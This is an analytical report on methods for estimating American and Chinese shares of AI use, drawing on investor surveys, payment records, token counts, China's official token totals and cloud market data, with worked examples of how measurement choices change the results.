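Some venture capital firms ask businesses whose models they use. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 32 percent of business use, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta's Llama 9 and DeepSeek 1. American companies therefore had at least 86 percent, and Chinese companies had between 1 and 14 percent, depending on who supplied the remaining 13 percent. The estimate measures use in finished products and internal systems rather than spending.

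The survey sampled 150 technical leaders at AI startups and large companies, according to BigDATAwire (2025). One percent of 150 is one or two people, so a few more heavy users of DeepSeek would have doubled or tripled its share. The survey supports the claim that American models dominated among companies like these, but it can't distinguish a Chinese share of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. The sample is also too small and selective to estimate global shares.

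In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models and OpenAI 27 percent, according to Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies, most of them multinationals, and put OpenAI first with about 56 percent of spending, according to The Decoder.

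Each investor's survey therefore favours a company it partly owns. The answers aren't necessarily biased, since startups and multinationals may buy from different suppliers. But an investor can more easily recruit respondents from companies it knows, and those companies may share its preferences. The disagreement hardly affects estimates of national shares, because both leading companies are American. However, neither sample is suited to detecting the use of Chinese models, which would be most popular among smaller, price-conscious companies in other countries.

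### What payment records show

Payment records can measure AI adoption without relying on people's memory or their willingness to answer a survey. Ramp examines the card payments and invoices of more than 85,000 American businesses that use its services, and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8 percent did so in October 2026. Anthropic received payments from 44.8 percent of businesses, OpenAI from 40.6 percent and SpaceXAI from 6.3 percent.

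A company can pay several suppliers, so these percentages are not market shares. Anthropic's and OpenAI's add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of all the businesses, or half of those that pay for AI, must pay both.

Ramp's customers aren't typical of American business, and the AI adoption rate it reports is more than twice the Census Bureau's. Its data also leaves out free tools and AI that comes with other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. Ramp has a commercial interest in publicising its data but no obvious stake in whether companies choose American or Chinese models.

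The records are most useful for measuring how heavily businesses use AI. The median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, compared with $801 among the top 10 percent of spenders and $10,200 among the top 1 percent. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of the businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the whole group. The number of customers could therefore stay the same while most of the spending moved to another country's models.

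Spending data can also understate growth in use. Businesses spent 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's tokens in October than in September and 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's, but the average price per token fell by 21 percent in a month. If both changes cover the same period, the businesses used nearly 30 percent more tokens.

Ramp can't see directly which companies use Chinese models, so as a proxy it counts businesses that pay routing platforms. In June 2026, 5.8 percent of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the figure was 6.4 percent by August, or 3.6 percent of all businesses in Ramp's data.

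Ramp thinks this proxy probably overstates the use of open-weight models, since customers can also use the platforms for closed American models. That isn't certain, because the proxy also misses companies that buy Chinese models from Amazon or run them on their own servers.

Few businesses use these platforms, but those that do spend heavily. In June their median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that paid for AI, and 96.4 percent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. This helps reconcile Ramp's data with the report that Chinese models handled about 60 percent of the tokens US companies sent through OpenRouter in July, since Chinese models can lead on routing platforms that most American businesses never use. Ramp concludes that Chinese models aren't replacing American suppliers. That is reasonable if replacing a supplier means taking the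 customer away altogether, but a company that moves most of its requests to a Chinese model and keeps one Claude subscription still counts as Anthropic's customer.

### Asking about Chinese models in other countries

The most useful survey for judging competition between the United States and China would ask companies in Brazil, Indonesia or Germany whose models they use. No 2026 survey of this kind appears to exist. The nearest substitute is a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 AI users by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that 87 percent of respondents in the EU and 71 percent in the United States were willing to adopt Chinese models, but more than half would do so only if the model ran on infrastructure outside China.

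Willingness to use Chinese models is a poor predictor of actual use. A company may be open to them for years without finding a reason to switch, or its lawyers may forbid them. The condition about infrastructure is more informative because it suggests that many European companies that adopt Chinese models will use them through American or European clouds.

Companies may also play down their use of Chinese models. After reports that Airbnb had adopted some, the company told CNBC that its use was "limited" and that its AI ran mainly on American models, as Sinolytics notes. That may be accurate, but a company with a strong interest in giving that answer might also give it in a survey, even if it were untrue.

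Some respondents don't know they use a Chinese model. Six of the ten best models from Japanese companies build on DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen, according to a Nikkei ranking that TrendForce describes. A Japanese bank that buys one of these six would truthfully name a Japanese supplier, although the base model is Chinese.

### Surveys of individuals across countries

Surveys of individuals can capture AI use that employers don't know about. In the United States, 35 to 40 percent of workers say they use AI on the job. But comparing countries is hard because survey companies often recruit respondents online, and in poorer countries many people are not online.

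Surveys of online adults can misrank countries by AI use among all adults, because the share of adults who are online differs between countries. In 2026, 86 percent of online adults surveyed in India and 79 percent in South Korea said they used AI tools, according to S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026). If 65 percent of adults in India and 97 percent in South Korea were online, and nobody offline used AI, the rates for all adults would be 56 percent in India and 77 percent in South Korea.

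Even 56 percent would probably be too high for India. People who join online survey panels tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than other internet users, and a panel run mainly in English would exaggerate these differences. Weighting by age and sex doesn't fully correct this, because a young farmer who joins an online panel may use AI more than one who doesn't. Interviews by phone or in person reach more people but cost much more.

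Translation is another problem because the everyday term for AI may suggest chatbots in one language and robots in another. Some people also use an assistant in a messaging app without thinking of it as AI. Naming products as examples makes the question clearer but can bias a supplier share. If the list contains ChatGPT and Gemini but not DeepSeek, some DeepSeek users will answer no. Even in English, changing a few words raised the Census Bureau's rate by 7 points. The four-country survey of executives largely avoided translation because three of its countries speak English, but a global survey can't.

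### Equal adoption rates with unequal use

An adoption rate gives daily and occasional users the same weight. Suppose two countries each have 50 million adults, 40 percent of whom use AI, and each user uses only one country's models. Users in the first country each send 10 requests a week, and most use Chinese models. Users in the second each send 100, and most use American models. Counting users would understate American models' share of the two countries' requests.

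| | First country | Second country | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Users | 20 million | 20 million | 40 million |
| Requests per user per week | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| All requests per week | 200 million | 2 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Share of users with Chinese models | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Requests to Chinese models per week | 160 million | 200 million | 360 million |
| Chinese share of requests | 80% | 10% | 16% |

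A survey of users would put Chinese models' share at 45 percent, nearly three times their share of requests. If the two countries' preferences were reversed, the survey would still show 45 percent, but Chinese models would answer 74 percent of requests. A tenfold difference is not extreme, since the top 10 percent of Ramp's businesses spend about 49 times as much per employee as the median business. The same error could arise within a single country if heavy and light users prefer different suppliers.

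### Questions for a survey of supplier share

A survey that measures national supplier shares would have to ask companies at least the following:

1. Which AI products, including those built into other software, did your company use last month?
2. Which model does each product use, and which base model did its developer start from?
3. Does the model's developer, a cloud company or your own company run it, and in which country?
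4. How many tokens did each model process last month, and how much did you pay for them?

One person at a company can rarely answer all four questions. The finance department has the invoices, while engineers are more likely to know the models and can look up token counts. The survey should allow "don't know" as an answer to the second question and report those answers separately instead of dividing them among the countries. Individuals are unlikely to know token counts or base models, but they can name the apps they use and look up the minutes spent in each in their phone's screen-time record.

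If 1 percent of businesses do most of the AI spending, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of them, and one company's change of supplier could move the estimated national share by several points. The survey should therefore include many more heavy users than a random sample would, then weight their answers down to match their real share of businesses.

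## Estimating AI use inside China

Most of the sources used to measure AI use in other countries reveal little about China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their usage data largely excludes it. People there mostly use AI through Chinese phone apps, which Windows telemetry can't record and foreign website trackers capture poorly. Developers can download models from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face, and few buy through OpenRouter.

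Chinese companies also buy their AI from Chinese clouds. The market research firm IDC valued the country's AI cloud market at 68.4 billion yuan (about $10 billion) in 2025. Alibaba had 29.7 percent, ByteDance 14.7, Baidu 8.2 and Huawei 7.9, according to 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026). Many other organisations run models on their own machines. Yanxia Lu, a research director at IDC, writes that government bodies and traditional enterprises still prefer to do this for data security and legal compliance.

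Analysts estimating AI use inside China have to rely on Chinese surveys, app rankings, company announcements and official totals. These cover far more of the country's AI use than foreign data does, but they count different things, and some of their publishers benefit from reporting high numbers.

### The claim that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market

Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek had 89 percent of the Chinese market in late 2025 shows how foreign data can mislead. Microsoft also estimated that 16.3 percent of working-age people in China used AI, which is about 160 million of the roughly 980 million people aged 15 to 64. If the 89 percent is a share of users and each person used only one chatbot, about 142 million people used DeepSeek and fewer than 18 million used ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and all other services combined.

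ByteDance's traffic makes that very hard to believe. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports that the company revealed in April 2026 that its Doubao models were processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day. A month earlier, the official total for the whole country was 140 trillion a day. Token counts don't measure the number of users, and a lot can change in a few months, but a company with a small fraction of 18 million users would be unlikely to reach that volume.

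If DeepSeek's share comes from Windows telemetry, as seems likely, it depends on which AI sites Microsoft tracks, and the examples that Microsoft has published are all American. A list with few Chinese services besides DeepSeek would produce a very high share for DeepSeek. In the following invented example, 1,000 people each use one service:

| Service | In a Windows browser | In a phone app | Total |
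|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Doubao | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| All others | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Suppose the telemetry tracks DeepSeek but misses Doubao and half the browser users of other services. It would record 90 users, 80 of them on DeepSeek, which is a share of 89 percent. With a complete list of sites, DeepSeek's share of browser users would be 50 percent. Its share would be 26 percent in a tracker that covers only phone apps, and 30 percent in a count of all users.

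Chinese trackers such as QuestMobile and Aicpb rank AI products by estimated users or visits. Their rankings can't be compared directly with Microsoft's figure, even if all the data is accurate, partly because many people use several chatbots. Some apps also offer another company's model. Tencent's Yuanbao, for example, has offered DeepSeek's model alongside Tencent's own, so a conversation there can count as use of both a Tencent app and a DeepSeek model.

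Companies' own user figures also depend on when users are counted. 艾媒咨询's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* says that promotions with "AI red envelopes", named after the traditional gifts of money, drew enormous attention at Lunar New Year in 2026. A company that announces its user count in February may be counting people who came for the money and soon left, so comparing that count with another company's December figure would be misleading. Daily and monthly figures also differ, because a person who opens an app once a month counts fully in the monthly figure but hardly at all in the daily average.

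The 89 percent shouldn't go into an estimate of supplier shares for China, though it may fairly describe the computers that Microsoft could observe.

### Counting people who use AI

Microsoft's estimate of China's AI adoption rate is doubtful too. It is slightly below Brazil's rate and equals the worldwide average. Microsoft's method pulls estimates towards that average for countries where few people share telemetry. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because Microsoft adjusts for devices and phones after that step.

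The main domestic alternative is the internet use survey by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that has run such surveys since 1997 and publishes the results twice a year. Its *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) covers generative AI. A survey can reach people who use AI only on their phones or through a chatbot inside a shopping or messaging app, so it should find more users than Windows telemetry does. It should find still more if it includes children or asks about the past six months rather than a shorter period.

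An analyst who takes a user count from such a survey should first check the age range, the period and the wording of the question. For instance, dividing a count of users of all ages by the working-age population would exaggerate the adoption rate. Not asking which products people use matters less in China than elsewhere, because nearly all the available products are Chinese.

### The official token total

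China is unusual in having an official figure for national token use. The National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, put it at 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). Cheng Yu's *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (2026) reports that it reached 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026. By June 2026 it had passed 500 trillion, which 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave as the latest figure in mid-November.

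The total therefore grew by a factor of 1.4 between December and March, then by 3.6 between March and June. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* links the growth to AI agents. That may well be right, since Alibaba's managers said that demand for tokens through its API was more than ten times as high in May and June as in the previous November and December. But the official total would also jump if more companies began reporting to the agency or if the agency started to count more kinds of use, and the news reports of the 500 trillion figure don't say what it covers.

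The agency's plans suggest that the definition is unsettled. In November 2026 its head, Liu Liehong, said it would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, National Business Daily reported. Until common standards are in place, companies may count tokens differently. One might include text that its servers reread from a cache, for example, while another leaves it out.

### What the total includes

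IDC's narrower count helps show what the official total must contain. It covers tokens that businesses use when they call models through public clouds. By this measure, China used 9.6 trillion tokens a day at the end of December 2025, about a tenth of the official total. In the first half of 2026, it used 2,858 trillion in total (雷, 2026, *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？*). At the official rate for June, the country would use that many in less than six days.

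Most of the official total must therefore come from use that IDC leaves out. Cheng Zi explains in *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* that IDC excludes ByteDance's own apps, such as Doubao and the image and video generator Dreamina. It also excludes AI that ByteDance uses inside its video platform Douyin and its office software Lark. Businesses' cloud use averaged about 16 trillion tokens a day in the first half of 2026. Even if ByteDance had supplied all of it, that would be only 13 percent of the 120 trillion that its Doubao models were processing in April. The rest presumably came mainly from its own products and internal work.

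The table shows what each total appears to cover. "Probably" marks an inference from the size of the total.

| Kind of use | IDC's count | ByteDance's Doubao total | Official national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses' calls through public clouds | Yes | Yes, for Doubao models | Yes |
| Chatbot apps, including free use | No | Probably | Probably |
| AI inside a company's own search, video and office products | No | Probably | Probably |
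| Video generation | Only through public clouds | Probably | Probably |
| Models on an organisation's own machines | No | No | Unclear |
| Foreign customers of Chinese data centres | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Yang thinks AI-generated video is the main reason ByteDance's total is so high, at 120 trillion tokens a day. The published numbers make this doubtful. According to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, a 15-second clip from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model takes about 309,000 tokens. If half of the daily tokens had gone to such clips, ByteDance would have produced about 194 million of them every day. Earlier in the year, a games company with an expensive subscription complained that it often had to wait more than three hours for a video.

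Yang assumes that a single video can take tens of millions of tokens, at least 30 times as many as one Seedance clip. That could be true of a longer video made from many clips and failed attempts, but 60 trillion tokens would still produce the same number of clips. On the business side, 钛媒体 uses Seedance's prices to estimate that video accounted for 2.6 to 4.3 percent of the tokens in IDC's count but about a third of the revenue. Chatbots, agents and ByteDance's internal systems probably make up more of the total than Yang suggests.

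Regional figures also depend on where a call is counted. According to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026), a Beijing official said that more than half of the country's calls were made in the city. Beijing has less than 2 percent of China's population, so the official is very unlikely to have meant where the users were. The calls were probably assigned to the location of the companies that handled them, such as ByteDance, which has its headquarters in Beijing.

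### Why the publishers want large numbers

The National Data Administration both measures token use and promotes it. Fortune (2026) reports that Liu has called tokens a "settlement unit" that links the supply of technology with demand, and has presented their growth as a sign of the industry's strength and a new opportunity for exports. Local governments have followed. Beijing has a three-year plan for its "token economy", Inner Mongolia has opened a trading platform for tokens, and Anhui encourages banks to offer "token loans". This promotion gives officials a reason to prefer a broad definition and local governments a reason to claim as many tokens as they can, though it doesn't prove that the total is wrong.

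ByteDance has similar incentives. Its cloud business, Volcano Engine, made token consumption a central target and weighted sales of model services several times as heavily as ordinary cloud sales when it rewarded staff. A salesperson therefore gains when a customer uses more tokens, even if the customer could do the same work with fewer. Yang mentions bargaining bots on Chinese shopping sites that talk to each other without producing any business, and even an accurate token count would include the tokens they use.

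### Shares of China's model-service market

IDC's reports also show how Chinese suppliers divide the business market, though the ranking depends on what is counted. On October 29, 2026, Volcano Engine and Alibaba's cloud division each announced that they were first in China, citing the same IDC report. Volcano Engine had 45.1 percent of all revenue from model services in the first half of the year, and Alibaba had 25.2 percent. For language models alone, Alibaba had 46.6 percent, Zhipu 10.6 percent and Volcano Engine 10.2 percent.

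Both claims were correct. Language models accounted for only 47 percent of the revenue, and most of Volcano Engine's income came from other models, such as Seedance. The headlines in 2025 were instead based on token shares, and Volcano Engine handled 49.5 percent of tokens that year.

The mix of products also makes revenue a poor guide to growth in use. Revenue from model services rose almost tenfold in a year, while token use rose a little over fivefold. Average revenue per million tokens rose from about 2 yuan to 3.7 because customers were buying more video, even though companies were still competing hard on price. An estimate of growth in use based on revenue would therefore be nearly twice the true figure.

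Alibaba and ByteDance are both Chinese, so which of them leads hardly matters for a national supplier share. Together they had 70.3 percent of model-service revenue, and the other suppliers that IDC names are also Chinese. This is good evidence that Chinese companies supply nearly all of the business market, though it doesn't give an exact percentage. It also doesn't show whose chips these companies use, which in many cases are Nvidia's.

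### Comparing China's total with Google's

Multiplying the official 500 trillion tokens a day by 30 gives 15,000 trillion, or 15 quadrillion, for June 2026. The largest American total described earlier is Google's 1.3 quadrillion a month for all its products, from October 2025. Dividing one by the other suggests that China uses more than 11 times as many tokens as Google handles, but most of that gap comes from eight months of very fast growth. The ratio is much smaller for dates that are closer together, and it falls below one when both totals cover only customers' API use:

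| What the totals cover | China, tokens a month | Google, tokens a month | China's total divided by Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use, latest figures | 15,000 trillion (June 2026) | 1,300 trillion (October 2025) | 11.5 |
| All use, closer dates | 3,000 trillion (December 2025) | 1,300 trillion (October 2025) | 2.3 |
| Customers' use through APIs | 290 trillion (December 2025) | 420 trillion (fourth quarter of 2025) | 0.7 |

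The last row uses IDC's count for China and Yang's figure of about 14 trillion tokens a day for Google. By these figures, Chinese businesses used fewer tokens across all models on public clouds than Google's API alone handled. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since Google's API customers include individual developers and IDC counts only businesses.

Comparing a country's total with a single company's is also odd. If China's official total grew steadily between June and December 2025, it was about 60 trillion tokens a day in mid-October. Google was then handling about 43 trillion a day and OpenAI's API about 9 trillion, a combined 52 trillion. American suppliers were ahead if ChatGPT, Claude, Meta's assistant and all other American services together added more than 8 trillion a day. They very probably did, so the official total is weak evidence that China led the world in token use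 at the time. No comparable American figures are available for June 2026, when China's total was eight times as high.

Estimates of China's own total for June 2026 also vary widely, from 0.7 to 15 quadrillion tokens, because they measure different things. The lower figure covers what businesses buy from public clouds. If that use grew steadily from 9.6 trillion tokens a day in December, the half-year total implies that it reached about 24 trillion a day by the end of June, or 0.7 quadrillion a month. The higher figure is the official count, which is closer to all the AI processing that large Chinese companies do. Which of the two to compare with a foreign figure depends on what the foreign figure covers.

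Even the lower figure may conflict with companies' own statements. Alibaba handled 28 percent of the tokens in IDC's count for 2025, which would be about 2.7 trillion a day in December. Ten times that is 27 trillion, more than the estimate for the whole market in June. Either most of the growth came in the last weeks of the half-year, or Alibaba's managers were counting demand that IDC excludes, such as orders from abroad or requests that Alibaba lacked the chips to serve.

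### China's home market in the denominator

China's share of world AI use can change by a factor of four or more depending on how an analyst treats its home market. Microsoft's rates for late 2025 imply about 864 million AI users worldwide, 160 million of them in China and 704 million elsewhere. The calculation here assumes that all users in China use Chinese services and that 5 percent of users elsewhere do. The 5 percent fits RAND's finding that Chinese chatbots had about 6 percent of website visits when China was included. The second column of results shows the shares if Microsoft missed two thirds of China's users and the true number was 480 million.

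| Treatment of China's home market | With 160 million users in China | With 480 million users in China |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 23% | 44% |
| Left out | 5% | 5% |
| Reported separately | 160 million at home, 5% share abroad | 480 million at home, 5% share abroad |

If the home market is included, the result depends mostly on how many people in China use AI, one of the least certain numbers in the calculation. Excluding the home market removes that uncertainty. Domestic use also dominates token counts. In early December 2026, Chinese models handled about 19 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, equal to about 4 percent of the official domestic total for June. Doubling that traffic would be a major success for Chinese developers abroad but would barely change a world total that included China.

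An estimate of export share should exclude China's home market from both the numerator and the denominator. American chatbots can't compete there on equal terms, so Chinese companies' share of that market is weak evidence of whether foreigners choose their products. But excluding only China favours American suppliers, because their own home market still counts. A comparison of the two countries' suppliers in third countries should therefore exclude both home markets. Excluding the United States makes little difference to a count of users, since Americans were only about 7 percent of the total. It would matter far more for spending, because the United States accounts for 44 percent of the world's cloud market.

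Including the home market makes sense for other questions, such as which country's companies process the most requests, learn from the most users or can spread their costs over the most customers. A company that sells only in China still gains experience and income there. For a general publication, it is safest to report the home market separately, so that readers can include it or not, depending on their question.

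Official token totals don't yet separate domestic from foreign use. People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026) describes a designer in Southeast Asia whose request is processed on servers in China, and calls the result a new kind of Chinese export. If the National Data Administration counts such requests, its total measures what data centres in China produce, and an analyst would have to subtract foreign customers' tokens to find domestic use. A count of production in China would also miss tokens that Chinese companies generate for users at home on chips rented abroad.

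A figure for tokens sold abroad would not capture all foreign use of Chinese AI, because foreign clouds also run Chinese models. An estimate of China's exports should therefore give separate figures for foreign requests that data centres in China handle and for use of Chinese models that run elsewhere.

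## Combining the measures and testing strategic claims

Estimates of China's share of AI vary widely depending on what is measured. Chips designed by Chinese companies provide about 3 percent of the world's installed AI computing power, while Chinese companies' models may handle as much as 74 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they count different things, but each can help test a claim that is specific enough for data to disprove.

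### A procedure for testing a claim

1. State the claim in one sentence, with a date and a number or comparison. Nobody can test "China is winning", but "more Indonesians used Chinese chatbots than American ones in 2026" is testable.
2. Name the layer, the rule for assigning nationality and what the total includes, especially whether it includes China's home market.
3. Choose the measure closest to the claim, even if another is more precise. Cloud revenue is easier to measure than chatbot use, but it can't show which chatbots people use.
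4. Give a range that allows for units nobody can assign to a country.
5. Correct the known biases, and state the assumption behind each correction.
6. Compare the result with a measure that has different errors.
7. Say what finding would refute the conclusion.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework from the US Congress's audit office, also begins with the purpose of the assessment. Analysts first choose an outcome that policymakers care about, such as influence over technical standards, and then look for indicators. The framework separates drivers, which help cause an outcome, from signals, which show progress towards it. For AI use, installed chips are a driver and answered requests are a signal.

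Correcting a bias often means dividing the market into parts. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate Chinese models' share of API tokens outside China. The analyst assumes that a tenth of these tokens pass through routing platforms, where Chinese models have 66 percent, and that Chinese models have 5 to 20 percent of the tokens customers buy directly. Their overall share is then 11 to 25 percent. The 66 percent is the middle of the OpenRouter range, and the other inputs are invented. In this example, better data from OpenRouter would hardly narrow the result, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from direct purchases.

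Comparing two measures is most useful when they err in opposite directions. Low prices reduce Chinese models' share of revenue but inflate their share of tokens by attracting repetitive traffic. If both measures covered the same customers, the Chinese share of useful work would probably lie between the two. Website visits and app downloads are a weaker check on each other, because both miss most business use.

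The table brings together the main figures for the two countries:

| Layer and rule | Unit and date | American share | Chinese share | Likely error in the Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by designer | H100e installed, end of 2025 | About 97% | About 3% | Slightly too low, because it omits Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals |
| Chips, by owner | H100e installed, end of 2025 | 71–93% | 7–13% | Too low for what Chinese companies use, because they also rent chips abroad |
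| Chips, by location | AI compute since 2022, reported October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Probably too low, because some smuggled chips cross borders undeclared |
| Cloud, by provider | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About 79% | About 10% | Unclear for AI, because most of the revenue comes from ordinary computing |
| Models, by developer | Annualised revenue of eight companies, 2026 | About 90% | About 10% | Too low for use, because Chinese prices are lower |
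| Models, by developer | OpenRouter tokens, week to December 6, 2026 | About 26% | 58–74% | Too high for the market outside China, because the customers are unusually keen on low prices |
| Open-weight models, by developer | Hugging Face downloads, year to spring 2026 | 36.5% | 41% | Too high for all models, because it omits closed American ones |
| Chatbot websites, by developer | Visits, August 2025 | 93% | 6% | Probably too low, because it omits self-hosting and most use inside China |
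| All AI services, by supplier | Users including those in China, late 2025 | Most of the rest | 23–44% | Depends mainly on how many people in China use AI |

### Why a single index is risky

Some analysts compare countries on many indicators at once. Rhodium Group scores eight layers, from raw materials and energy to devices and applications, on a scale from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). Most scores are simply a country's share of world supply multiplied by four. The company gives a score for each layer but doesn't combine them into an overall total. Anyone who does combine them can get either country to win:

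| How the scores are combined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All eight layers, weighted equally | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| Only semiconductors, cloud, models and applications | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| All eight layers, with America's allies added to its score | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| All eight layers, with models scored by website visits | 1.47 | 1.43 |

China leads when all eight layers count equally, largely because it dominates raw materials and device assembly. The United States leads if semiconductors, cloud, models and applications together have more than about 64 percent of the weight. The data can't determine whether those four layers should have 50 percent of the weight, as they do when all layers count equally, or 70 percent.

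The last row keeps equal weights but replaces one of the eight scores, the one for models. Rhodium Group bases that score on test results and downloads of open-weight models, which gives China 2.7 and the United States 2.5. The last row instead multiplies each country's share of website visits by four, which gives the United States 3.7 and China 0.2. This change is enough to put the United States narrowly ahead overall.

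It can also be hard to tell from a score how it assigns nationality. Rhodium Group gives the United States only 0.7 for semiconductors, barely more than China's 0.6, although American companies design nearly all the world's AI chips. The US score is low because Rhodium counts production where it takes place, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and includes ordinary chips for cars and appliances. That makes sense for a study of supply chains, but a reader could easily mistake the score for a measure of whose AI chips the world uses.

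*The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), written for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), compares countries on 19 variables in six groups: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. For most variables, the leading country scores 1 and the others score a fraction of that. Each group's score is a simple average of its variables' scores. The paper concludes that the United States is still ahead but that China is closing the gap in compute.

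Grouping the variables affects how much each one counts. Intellectual property has six variables and compute has two, so averaging the six groups would give each compute variable three times the weight of each intellectual property variable, such as the number of patents. Averaging all 19 variables directly would give them equal weight.

The compute score also depends on a weak proxy. Lang and colleagues use the total power capacity of data centres because internationally comparable figures for AI computing aren't public. The United States has more than 50 gigawatts and China has 31, so China scores about 0.6 on this variable. But Lang and colleagues also cite an estimate by Exponential View that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China, which would give China about 0.1. The proxy makes the two countries look much closer than they are because much of the capacity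 runs ordinary computing and American data centres have more and better AI chips.

None of BCG's 19 variables measures how much people use AI or whose AI they use. The comparison may be useful for judging which country can develop more AI in future, but it can't support a claim about market share.

Overlap between layers is a further problem for any index. The Brazilian firm's request in the earlier example is counted in three layers because it uses American chips, an American cloud and a Chinese model. Averaging the layers makes the request two thirds American and one third Chinese, but that doesn't show who earned the money or who could cut off the service. The chip and cloud scores also partly repeat each other, because American cloud companies are the biggest buyers of American chips.

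Separate indicators avoid these problems. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), a report by a commission that the Washington think tank convened, proposes a national scorecard with indicators for public trust, innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and allies. The commission finds that current measurement focuses too much on models' test scores, leaves data scattered across agencies, and does not separate early warnings from later outcomes.

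The last criticism applies to market shares. Orders for chips and developers' choice of base models can change long before revenue does, so a country could lose its lead among developers while its companies still report record sales. An analyst should therefore show early and late indicators side by side rather than average them. But the scorecard is meant to assess American competitiveness broadly, so it includes measures such as public trust and teacher training, which could improve without foreigners using more American AI.

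### American technology and 80 percent of global compute

David Sacks's 80 percent figure was a target for about 2030. As a claim about the present, it is true, probably true or false, depending on the rule used to assign nationality.

If "American technology" means chips that American companies designed, the share is about 97 percent and the claim is true by a wide margin. Chinese designers would have needed about 4.4 million H100e to have 20 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. That is six times Huawei's estimated output for 2024 and 2025, a gap larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

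The claim is probably true if chips are counted by owner. The five hyperscalers held 71 percent, and Chinese companies held about 8.5 percent, including smuggled chips. American companies would need to own about 44 percent of the remainder to reach 80 percent. They probably do, since the remainder includes xAI and CoreWeave, but nobody has published a breakdown that proves it. The claim is false if chips are counted by location, because the American share is then 72 percent.

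One Chinese source puts China ahead of the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, gives China 39 percent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31 percent. At the end of 2025, 39 percent of the world's stock would have been about 8.6 million H100e, more than four times the estimate for China with smuggled chips included. The academy may count types of hardware or planned capacity that Epoch AI leaves out. Unless the academy's method explains the gap, its figure is weak evidence against the American lead, which appears in sales, ownership and customs data.

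Sacks's target also looks achievable for chips by designer. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if production goes badly, and for more than 6 million if it goes very well. At the average speed of Huawei's 2026 chips, 6 million would equal about 3.5 million H100e. Nvidia is expected to sell 23 million H100e in 2026, so even this best case would give Huawei only 13 percent of the two companies' combined output. Memory shortages make the best case unlikely, though Huawei's chips will get faster. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would be the clearest early sign that the American share could fall below 80 percent.

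### Have Chinese models overtaken American ones?

The answer depends on whether "use" means tokens, people or money, and whether it includes China.

The claim is strongest when it counts tokens and includes China's home market. Lang and colleagues say that China was on course to process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. The official Chinese total of 500 trillion tokens a day in June makes this plausible. Google and the OpenAI API together handled about 52 trillion a day in October 2025, and would have had to grow nearly tenfold in eight months to match the Chinese total. Such growth is possible, since Lang and colleagues also report that Google's monthly volume once grew about 50-fold in a year, and other American companies would add to the American total. Without American figures for June 2026 and a clear definition of the Chinese total, the claim remains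 unproven.

Outside China, Chinese models lead in tokens on OpenRouter and in downloads of open-weight models, but there is no good evidence that they lead in overall use. The same OpenRouter data shows a near tie in requests.

Counting users gives a clearer answer. Even if China had three times as many AI users as Microsoft estimates, Chinese services would have only about 44 percent of the world's users. Most of the rest use American services, so the claim is probably false by number of users. It is clearly false by revenue.

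Measured shares also depend on the type of user. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that Chinese and American developers adopted major open models at similar rates just after release, but that growth levelled off sooner among the Americans. Scientists at institutions in both countries also used the models widely. In commercial settings, however, Chinese models were selectively absent. Generalising from developers or scientists to companies would therefore overestimate Chinese models' share.

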